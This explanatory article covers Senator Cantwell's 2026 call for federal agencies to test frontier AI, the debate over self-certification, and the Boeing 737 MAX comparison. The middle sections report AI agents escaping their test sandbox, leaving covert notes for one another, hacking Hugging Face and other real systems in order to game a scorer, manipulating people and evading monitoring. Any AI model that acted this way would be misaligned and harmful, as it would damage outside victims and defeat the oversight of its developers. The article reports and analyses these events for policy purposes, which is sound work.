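# Senator Cantwell's call for federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier AI models

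## What Cantwell said at the hearing of 30 July 2026

Maria Cantwell of Washington State is the senior Democrat on the US Senate committee that handles much of technology policy. At a hearing on artificial intelligence and telecommunications networks on 30 July 2026, she argued that government experts in cybersecurity, biology and nuclear weapons should help check the most capable AI models, and she objected to letting companies certify themselves. Her office went further in a press release the same day, saying that federal agencies should lead the testing.

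A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and laws and proposals define the term differently. Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it, for example by checking whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies already do some of this testing voluntarily. People disagree about whether government specialists should also test models, and whether a company may refuse.

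### What a ranking member can do

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation covers subjects including communications, civil aviation, technology policy, and standards and measurement, according to Wikipedia's *United States Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, put its jurisdiction at forty percent of the economy in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*. Standards and measurement are the business of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the government's AI testing center. The center was called CAISI at the time of the hearing and is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

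Cantwell is the committee's ranking member, the top member of the minority party. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (2026), by the Georgetown law professor David Rapallo, describes a post with its own staff and budget for inquiries, reports and legislative proposals, and with the right to question any witness who appears. A ranking member cannot compel witnesses to appear, and the chair decides when to hold a hearing, on what subject and with which witnesses. A subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, requires either a majority vote or a chair with authority to issue one alone. According to *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide for clients from the law firm Covington, the committee had still not adopted its rules by June 2025, probably because Cruz, the chair, wanted that authority.

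The minority does have one way to influence the witness list. Except in the Appropriations Committee, it may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, according to the staff checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). But the majority picks the day and can pick one months later, so in practice, Rapallo writes, minorities often settle for a single witness at the main hearing. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, very likely came to testify this way. The Senate Commerce Committee's notice of the hearing (2026) listed three other people and added that one more might follow. Cantwell later told Ramzanali that "we invited you here because we thought you could help us."

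### A hearing about fiber and permits

The Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Media, chaired by Nebraska Republican Deb Fischer, held the hearing. Cantwell sits on it, as on every subcommittee, because of her post. The hearing was titled "Intelligent Networks: Powering Artificial Intelligence and Transforming Communications." According to the notice, it would examine how AI could make networks more reliable and secure, and how the government could help by removing "burdensome regulations." Cruz added a line about cutting red tape and the race with China. In her prepared remarks, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks* (2026), Fischer cautioned that the hearing was "not intended to be a referendum on the merits of artificial intelligence." She wanted to know how AI traffic affects networks, what obstructs new ones, and how AI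 could help run them.

Three of the four witnesses gave her answers to that. Jonathan Spalter, who heads USTelecom, the trade association of broadband companies, called permitting the "single largest roadblock" to networks fit for AI (Spalter, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jonathan Spalter*). He told of a company that waited two years to bring fiber into Big Bend, a desert national park, because officials had to review the park's forest resources. He asked Congress to pass three permitting bills and to renew the 2015 law under which companies share information about cyber threats with one another and with the government.

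Bob Everson, a chief architect at the network equipment maker Cisco, reported that in Cisco's tests an AI agent, software that carries out a task by itself, generated 450 percent more traffic than a person doing the same job. He asked for support for American-built network technology, faster permits, and a steady supply of radio spectrum (Cisco, *The Future of Connectivity*). Dan Watermeier, a member of the Nebraska Public Service Commission, argued for rural fiber and the public funds that keep it running (*Intelligent Networks*, 2026). Spalter's and Watermeier's written testimony and Everson's opening statement do not mention testing AI models.

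The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, concentrated on broadband grants, network resilience and cyber defense, judging by his office's *Ranking Member Luján Leads Telecommunications and Media Subcommittee Hearing*. The trade press covered the hearing as one about construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Panel Hears Permitting Reform, Fiber Critical to Supporting AI Growth* (2026) covers Fischer and the other three witnesses at length but does not mention Cantwell or Ramzanali. Fischer's column for Nebraska readers, *Why Connectivity Matters More Than Ever in the Age of AI* in the Alliance Times-Herald, is about the farms, hospitals and banks that need a fast connection. Cyberattacks on networks were part of the hearing's announced subject, but Cantwell herself introduced pathogens and bomb triggers, which were outside it.

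### The exchange with Ramzanali

The Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), records Cantwell's whole turn. She began by recalling that she and a "colleague from Indiana", who had just called AI a national security issue, had worked on "the first federal role for our government in AI policy" about six years earlier. She named neither the colleague nor the law. The colleague must be Todd Young, the only Indiana senator on the subcommittee, and the law is almost certainly the FUTURE of AI Act, which Cantwell and Young introduced in 2020 with Ed Markey of Massachusetts.

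That law had a modest purpose. The bill directed the Commerce Secretary to set up a panel of outside experts to make recommendations on issues such as jobs, privacy and competitiveness, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the bill cleared the committee on 22 July 2020 and then died as a separate measure. Congress created the panel anyway, on 1 January 2021, inside the annual defense authorization act. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the panel must advise the president and the federal AI initiative's office and report at least every three years. It has no power to examine anyone's model, so "the first federal role" is a generous description. Both senators still claim the panel with some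 pride; Sen. Young's office (2026) credits their 2020 act with creating it.

Cantwell then turned to the dangers of AI, starting with OpenAI's disclosure the week before that one of its models had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She said AI can design viruses and toxins and give step-by-step instructions for engineering resistant "super bugs." She also named uranium enrichment and the design of nuclear bomb triggers, and worried about how many more people around the world would gain access to that knowledge.

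Cantwell spent the most time on cyberattacks. The committee had held many hearings on attacks against the private sector, telecommunications companies and pipelines, but she said the new threat made all that look like "child's play." Unlike buggy software, she said, software that writes itself and attacks other systems was a new problem. She compared it to a corrosive chemical working inside a network without its owners' knowledge.

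Cantwell cited an incident only for the cyber danger. For biology and nuclear weapons, she asserted what models can do without citing any test results. That is forgivable in a timed question, but it leaves open how large those dangers are.

Cantwell ruled out self-certification, in which developers themselves declare that their models meet the safety requirements, and asked what to put in place instead. She understood Ramzanali's testimony to mean that the Hugging Face incident had made it clear that AI needed regulation and "not self-certification." She wanted "some regime" but did not describe it, and she did not use the word "mandatory" in her remarks.

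Ramzanali told Cantwell that critical infrastructure needs hardening in any case. He called pre-deployment testing "the role of government" because the government has biologists and nuclear weapons specialists, many of them at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He said the government should use all of them in testing to learn which threats are coming. In this spoken answer, he did not say that a model should have to pass the tests before its release.

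Ramzanali also wanted the government to look at the whole supply chain behind each threat. In biology, a model that can help design a pathogen is only one link. An attacker must also obtain biological agents and do the laboratory work, perhaps through a "cloud lab" that runs experiments for remote customers. He worried that nobody was looking at every link. He credited both the Biden and the Trump administrations with progress but called it incremental overall. If he is right about the other links, a test score alone cannot show how dangerous a model is, because the same ability matters more where materials and lab time are easy to buy.

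Cantwell then asked Ramzanali to agree that "we shouldn't be fearful about these national security organizations within our government being involved." She said some people, whom she did not name, were proposing self-certification because "we just have to go fast." She said she would rather move fast to agree on the right layers of security, which often takes some of the smartest people in the federal government, particularly when biological or nuclear weapons are involved. Ramzanali agreed, saying that a voluntary regime did not match the scale of the problem and that the country does not accept paperwork as the response to massive safety concerns in any other field. Cantwell said self-certification had not worked in aviation, then returned to cyberattacks. Ramzanali warned against a future in which AI-based attacks on banks and hospitals become routine.

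Cantwell's time was up, but she asked Fischer for one more question, about an international regime. Ramzanali thought this was the hardest part because countries' interests diverge. He offered the International Telecommunication Union as a precedent. It began with the telegraph, because messages crossed borders and governments needed a common system. Cantwell wanted to think about arms control, including how "non-proliferation regimes" had functioned and what they might suggest for AI, but she did not elaborate. It isn't obvious how far that comparison applies, because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but anyone who holds a model's file can copy it.

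### The transcript and the press release

The strongest version of Cantwell's position comes from her office's press release on the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. It states that she "made clear" that federal experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security "must take the lead in testing Frontier AI models." The release paraphrases her rather than quoting her, and nothing in the transcript matches the sentence. At the hearing, Cantwell asked whether anyone should fear the involvement of national security bodies, and it was Ramzanali who said testing was the government's job. Cantwell also used the word "advanced" rather than "frontier."

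The release may still be right about what Cantwell wants, since a written statement in a senator's name is arguably a better guide to her position than a question she put together on the spot. But "involved" and "lead" describe different systems. Government specialists who advise a company on the tests it runs are involved, but they lead only if they choose the tests and their result is the one that counts. The statement that they should lead comes from the release, not from her words at the hearing.

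Her office also cut the question about fear, the aviation remark and the closing exchange on international rules. The remaining argument is tidier and more domestic than the one she made at the hearing.

### Salt Typhoon and the FCC

A hacking group known as Salt Typhoon, which works for the Chinese state, connects all this to telecommunications. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) recounts how the group, starting in 2021, broke into at least eight US carriers and reached the systems they use for lawful wiretaps. From there it could locate phone users and intercept the calls and texts of prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris, who were all candidates at the time. The hackers relied largely on stolen credentials and known but unpatched flaws. In February 2026 an FBI official described the threat as still very much ongoing.

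The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, responded in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It ruled that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 wiretapping law, required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, and proposed that they draw up cybersecurity plans. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025), the ruling also suggested that a carrier could break the law by neglecting certain security practices.

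On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission rescinded its earlier ruling by two votes to one. The FCC (2025) called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and cited months of talks in which carriers had shown stronger defenses. Spalter's association, USTelecom, and two other industry groups welcomed the decision in their *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), arguing that companies need agility to deal with complex threats and that prescriptive rules had only hindered them. Commissioner Anna Gomez objected, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix their weaknesses.

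The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Carr's majority may well have been right that a wiretapping statute is a poor basis for cybersecurity rules, but that does not show whether carriers will secure their networks without such rules. The commission relied on the carriers' own assurances on that question. The FBI's warning three months later casts some doubt on those assurances, although a continuing threat does not prove that any particular carrier remains compromised.

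Well before the July hearing, Cantwell wrote to Carr to oppose the reversal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr’s FCC* quotes her complaint of "a pattern of weakness on national security issues." She had also asked for information about the carriers' defenses. The committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* recounts a December 2025 hearing at which a witness told her that carriers should be subject to a "verification regime" that would produce what she had "asked for and didn't receive." With AI, she again took up the dispute over how far the government should take a company's word for its own security.

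The parallel is limited, because testing AI models before release would not have stopped Salt Typhoon, which got in through stolen credentials and old vulnerabilities. Ramzanali argued that AI makes it more dangerous to leave such vulnerabilities unfixed, and cited two reports from the AI company Anthropic. The first, from August 2025, described a Chinese hacker who had used Anthropic's Claude model in a campaign that appears to have compromised Vietnamese telecommunications providers. The second, released days before the FCC's vote that November, disclosed that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets. He therefore paired hardening networks with testing models, and treated them as separate duties for separate companies.

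### What Ramzanali asked for in writing

Ramzanali's written testimony was blunter than his oral testimony. He wrote that companies currently test their own models and disclose incidents voluntarily, agencies publish best practices and make one-off deals with companies, and researchers report the flaws they find. He considers this insufficient. He wants the government to mandate testing before release and to require mitigations for the risks found in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He wants the testing done by agencies that can work with infrastructure operators to repair vulnerabilities. A test would then be useful even if the model were released unchanged. If it found a vulnerability in a hospital's software, for example, the hospital would have a chance to fix it before the model's release.

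Ramzanali would apply the requirement to open-weight models too. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot recall or restrict it afterwards. He accepts that mitigation has to work differently for these models. He insists that no testing rule should amount to a ban on them, because they help competition, research and the response to cyber intrusions.

This looks like the least finished part of his proposal. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model, but the last real chance to act on an open-weight model is before its release. If a test finds a danger that retraining can't remove, a duty to mitigate begins to conflict with a promise not to ban. He may mean only that the rules should not exclude open-weight models as a class, which would leave room to stop a particular one. He gave no example of a mitigation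 that would be sufficient.

Ramzanali also did not define which models the mandate would cover, pick the lead agency or propose a penalty for refusal, all of which a statute would need. But model testing takes up only a few paragraphs of a document that is mostly about telecommunications history, data centers and what he regards as an investment bubble. He was speaking for himself, not for Vanderbilt.

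Even so, the regulatory mandate Cantwell asked for in July goes well beyond the Future of AI Innovation Act, which she had reintroduced with Young and two other senators in February 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, the act would give NIST's center a basis in law and have it develop voluntary standards. The national laboratories would take part in testbeds where companies could evaluate their own systems.

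Ramzanali also asked the committee to investigate the OpenAI incident and establish the facts and the missteps. Cantwell could assign her own staff to this, but forcing OpenAI to hand over records would take Republican votes.

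## The OpenAI test that led to a break-in at Hugging Face

The incident Cantwell opened with took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its own models could hack. The models, working as agents, escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Although nobody had told them to attack a real company, they then broke into Hugging Face to find a way to pass the test.

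### The evaluation and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI (2026) deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test, because a refusal reveals little about whether a model could do the task. It left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its commercial products.

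Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a safeguarded form, and an internal research model that did most of the damage. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI called the second a "pre-release model." A week later, two days before the hearing, OpenAI added that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, a detail that is important to Cantwell's argument.

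OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to training runs in May. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work in isolation, but some began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, agents had also used that service to reach the internet. Their activity took the service down in early July. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new place to leave messages and a new route to the internet.

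On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. Over the next three days agents combined these with previously unknown flaws, ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, The Decoder reports.

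Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, contacted the FBI, and went public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not start the investigation until 19 July, when it received an alert about odd activity inside its own network. A day later it traced the intrusion to its own models.

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt by the models to steal the test's solutions. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated more fully. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden strings. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.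 OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that, besides breaking into Hugging Face, the models had used credentials exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services, and had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI added in its August report that an agent had taken over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

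### What OpenAI missed, and its reply

The main criticism is that OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios reported these missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and one critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well.

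OpenAI largely conceded the point. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. In its defense, it said that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. It also said that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI had not been running that system on these evaluations.

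OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. But Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

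Outsiders know as much as they do because OpenAI let METR investigate, on OpenAI's own terms. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR says its report notes anything important that the company removed. It also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them, but an investigator who depends on being invited back is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to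 enter.

### What the companies disclosed later

On the day of the hearing, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that a search of its records from 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

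A fourth case, from January, turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

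OpenAI reported a very similar case in early August, also involving Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Government testers had trouble too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a Claude agent that tried to manipulate people during hacking tests permitted by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

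OpenAI's September disclosures were more awkward because they concerned things it had kept quiet about or reported late. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the posts a day after the researchers published their findings. On 16 September, OpenAI issued a voluntary framework for reporting such behavior.

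OpenAI's models had also entered Australian government websites in June, including a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Australia's prime minister said officials heard about it almost three months later. The agents did not reach individual medical records. OpenAI apologized for the intrusions and for its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Days later it disclosed a hack of another Australian agency.

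### Tens of thousands of incidents

In October Cantwell and the South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds wrote to the White House that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, lists escapes from sandboxes, bypassed safeguards and evaded monitoring.

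The figure almost certainly comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources. An incident in that report is any case in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including both hijacking a website and failing in an attempt to get around a guardrail. Some cases come from exercises in which the company was trying to make its model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the company.

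That definition makes large totals easy to reach. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of a test it could not pass any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents. By contrast, Anthropic's search for break-ins at real organizations found four.

The senators' sentence accurately describes what is under examination, but a reader would probably picture tens of thousands of escapes, which Mills does not report. The number does show that models often try things their developers have ruled out. It is a poor measure of how often anyone gets hurt, although Mills' sources expected the total to grow and many cases have not become public.

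### Would a government test have prevented it?

At the hearing, Cantwell cited the break-in as a reason not to let companies certify themselves. The incident supports her argument fairly well, because OpenAI's staff saw the signs but misjudged them, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

The incident is much weaker evidence for testing models before release, which was Ramzanali's remedy. The harm arose during OpenAI's own evaluation, so a government check just before release would have come too late. For the research model that did most of the damage, the check would never have happened, because no release was planned. Any access period tied to a release, such as the 30-day window under President Trump's June order, has the same limits.

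OpenAI also had ample information about what its models could do. By the time it disclosed the break-in, the UK AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex hacking operations. A test of the finished product might even have been reassuring, because in OpenAI's experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial models could cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems more than a hundredfold.

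Testing before release is still useful for a different danger, that customers, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, might misuse such abilities. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. The break-in is a reason to measure these abilities before the public gets them, because it is good evidence that they work against real companies, but it doesn't show that measuring them would have protected Hugging Face.

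Earlier access might have helped, but only if the testers had looked in the training records, where the first note between agents appeared on 12 May, two months before the break-in. OpenAI would have learned little from a high score on a hacking test in June. Even with the records, success would have been far from certain, given that Anthropic's auditors had full access to their own models and did not foresee any trouble.

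Rules for secure test facilities seem to fit this incident best. A rule requiring only isolation would probably have failed, since OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents. Compulsory monitoring and a duty to stop would have been more useful. If any unexplained alert had automatically halted the evaluation, the alert on 27 June would have stopped it two weeks before the attack, and someone would have had to work out what the message board was for. The British case suggests that government laboratories need the same rules.

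Incident reporting would have depended on OpenAI recognizing that it had an incident, and in May and June it didn't. Reporting would more surely help victims, who could change their passwords within days instead of months. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face break-in, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill's reporting duty applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." Read literally, that wording would exempt the break-in.

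All three measures would have missed the research model if they applied only to models intended for release. The government would need some authority over models that a company uses only internally, and people who can understand what they find. METR's team had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to review about 1,300 very long transcripts.

Cantwell did not specifically ask for any of these measures in July, though her call for "some regime" and for layers of security could cover all of them. Her office demanded that federal agencies lead the testing but did not specify at what stage. If agencies had led it from the first training run, they might have caught the message board. But Ramzanali, whose testimony she drew on, tied his proposed mandate to a model's release. The closest either of them came to incident reporting was his request that the committee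 investigate what had gone wrong at OpenAI, a single inquiry after the fact.

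## Company self-certification, private audits and government testing

The break-in at Hugging Face gave Cantwell an example of a developer that misread its own warning signs, but it didn't settle who should vouch for a model. The developer can certify its own model, an outside body that isn't the government can check it in a third-party audit, or a federal agency can test it. How far anyone should trust the result depends on details such as who pays whoever does the checking.

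| | Self-certification | Third-party audit | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The developer, or a voluntary pact it has joined | Today, mostly the developer and auditor by contract; a public body could do it | A federal agency, within whatever law Congress passes |
| Who sees the evidence | The developer's own staff | The auditor, as far as the contract or a law allows | Agency specialists, including people with security clearances |
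| Who pays the checker | The developer | Usually the developer | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges the industry |
| Who answers for a mistake | The developer, usually after the harm | The developer, and the auditor if the law makes it liable | Officials, to the president and Congress, and rarely to a court |

Real schemes combine features from these columns. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that one House bill would have some developers hire an outside auditor only to confirm that they follow a safety framework they wrote themselves.

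The last row is less favorable to government than people might expect. In a 1984 case about a fire aboard a Boeing 707, the Supreme Court held that victims could not sue the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over its decision to spot-check designs rather than inspect everything. The same rule might well prevent people harmed by a model that a federal agency had passed from suing the agency, and they would have a better chance of suing the developer.

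### Whom Cantwell had in mind

Cantwell attributed the idea of self-certification to "some people," but no prominent proposal from that month quite matches it. Two weeks before the hearing, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of the three leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release.

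Hassabis set out the most detailed plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. A week before the hearing, Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI* that support for the idea was building. Because the industry would police its members, the plan is a form of self-regulation rather than self-certification, in which each company vouches for itself.

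The Trump administration is the more likely target of Cantwell's criticism. In early July it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Ramzanali's reply to Cantwell combined self-certification and voluntary standards in the phrase "self-certification voluntary regime." Cantwell probably combined them too, and meant any scheme that a company may decline. If she also meant Hassabis's plan, she was a little unfair to him, since it ends in a compulsory test and involves the national laboratories.

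Her description fits events after the hearing better. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the end of September. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that it raised questions about enforcement. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco delighted. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the pact as a path toward self-regulation, though with some questions remaining. Yet even this pact includes a promise of independent audits, and hardly anyone with influence defends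 pure self-certification by name.

### The case for trusting the developer

There is still a decent case for self-certification. A developer's staff know things about a model that an outsider would struggle to learn in a month, such as what went into its training and which fixes they tried and abandoned. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest using that knowledge through internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Listed companies and banks already have them. In principle these auditors can see everything, and keeping the work in-house reduces the risk that sensitive technical information leaks. Gomez and colleagues concede that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

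Testing also needs to be fast. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days, so a 30-day review would last more than a quarter of that interval, though other work would continue during it. Findings about a model's behavior also become outdated quickly because users keep discovering ways around its safeguards, and the product may change before a slow examiner certifies it.

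Another fear is that officials would use a testing power for political ends. An agency that can delay releases could use that power against a company the president dislikes. This concern has become harder to dismiss since the hearing because staff at CAISSI, the government's testing center, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Self-certification gives a company no reason to look for problems with its own product just before launch. Hassabis himself writes that developers are locked in an intense race and that advances are outpacing understanding of the technology. A company can also lower the standards it sets for itself. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some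 of their safety protocols. Particular changes may have been justified, but the companies didn't need outside approval to make them.

The point about inside knowledge is true, but it is mostly a reason to let outsiders see more. The political worry applies more strongly to a power to block releases than to a power to run tests and publish the results.

### Boeing and the FAA

When Cantwell said self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation," she was almost certainly referring to the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, the plane's new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

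A new airliner needs a certificate from the FAA, which writes the safety standards. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of checking a design against those standards. At Boeing, a unit of the company's own employees, paid by Boeing, did this work on the FAA's behalf.

Democratic staff of a House committee investigated Boeing and the FAA over the 737 MAX for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five causes they identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Conflicted representation refers to the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, this arrangement in several instances left the FAA unaware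 of important information that could have made the aircraft safer.

For example, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a misfire of the 737 MAX's flight-control software within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing did not pass the result to the FAA.

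Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that House investigators also criticized the government. They found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing, and they described the relationship as regulatory capture. The 737 MAX case suggests that putting a federal agency in charge is not enough on its own.

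Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Cantwell helped write as her committee's ranking member. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer picks for its delegated unit, and managers may not interfere with those employees' work. The agency may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The act kept delegation, and an expert panel it created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganized unit still left room for retaliation, such as through decisions on salaries and furloughs.

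Congress kept delegation partly because the FAA depended on it. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Delegation had grown over decades in part because the agency lacked the staff and specialist knowledge to check everything. Government testing of AI may face the same shortage sooner, because people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

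The comparison with Boeing understates Cantwell's case in one respect. Boeing's employees worked to a government standard, certification was compulsory, and the FAA could ground the aircraft. A voluntary AI regime has none of these safeguards, so if company checkers failed at Boeing, there is little reason to expect them to do better at AI companies.

The comparison with aviation is weak in other respects. Commercial flying became remarkably safe during the decades when the FAA was delegating, so one disaster is little evidence of how often delegation fails. Engineers broadly agree on what a safe airliner is, and crash investigators can usually find out why one wasn't safe, but nobody has a comparable standard for AI models. The main danger with an airliner is that it malfunctions, whereas a model that helps someone build a weapon may be working exactly as its user wants. The lesson for AI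 is that an examiner who depends on the company for both wages and evidence will miss what the company would rather not show, not that self-certification fails in general.

### What a private audit can establish

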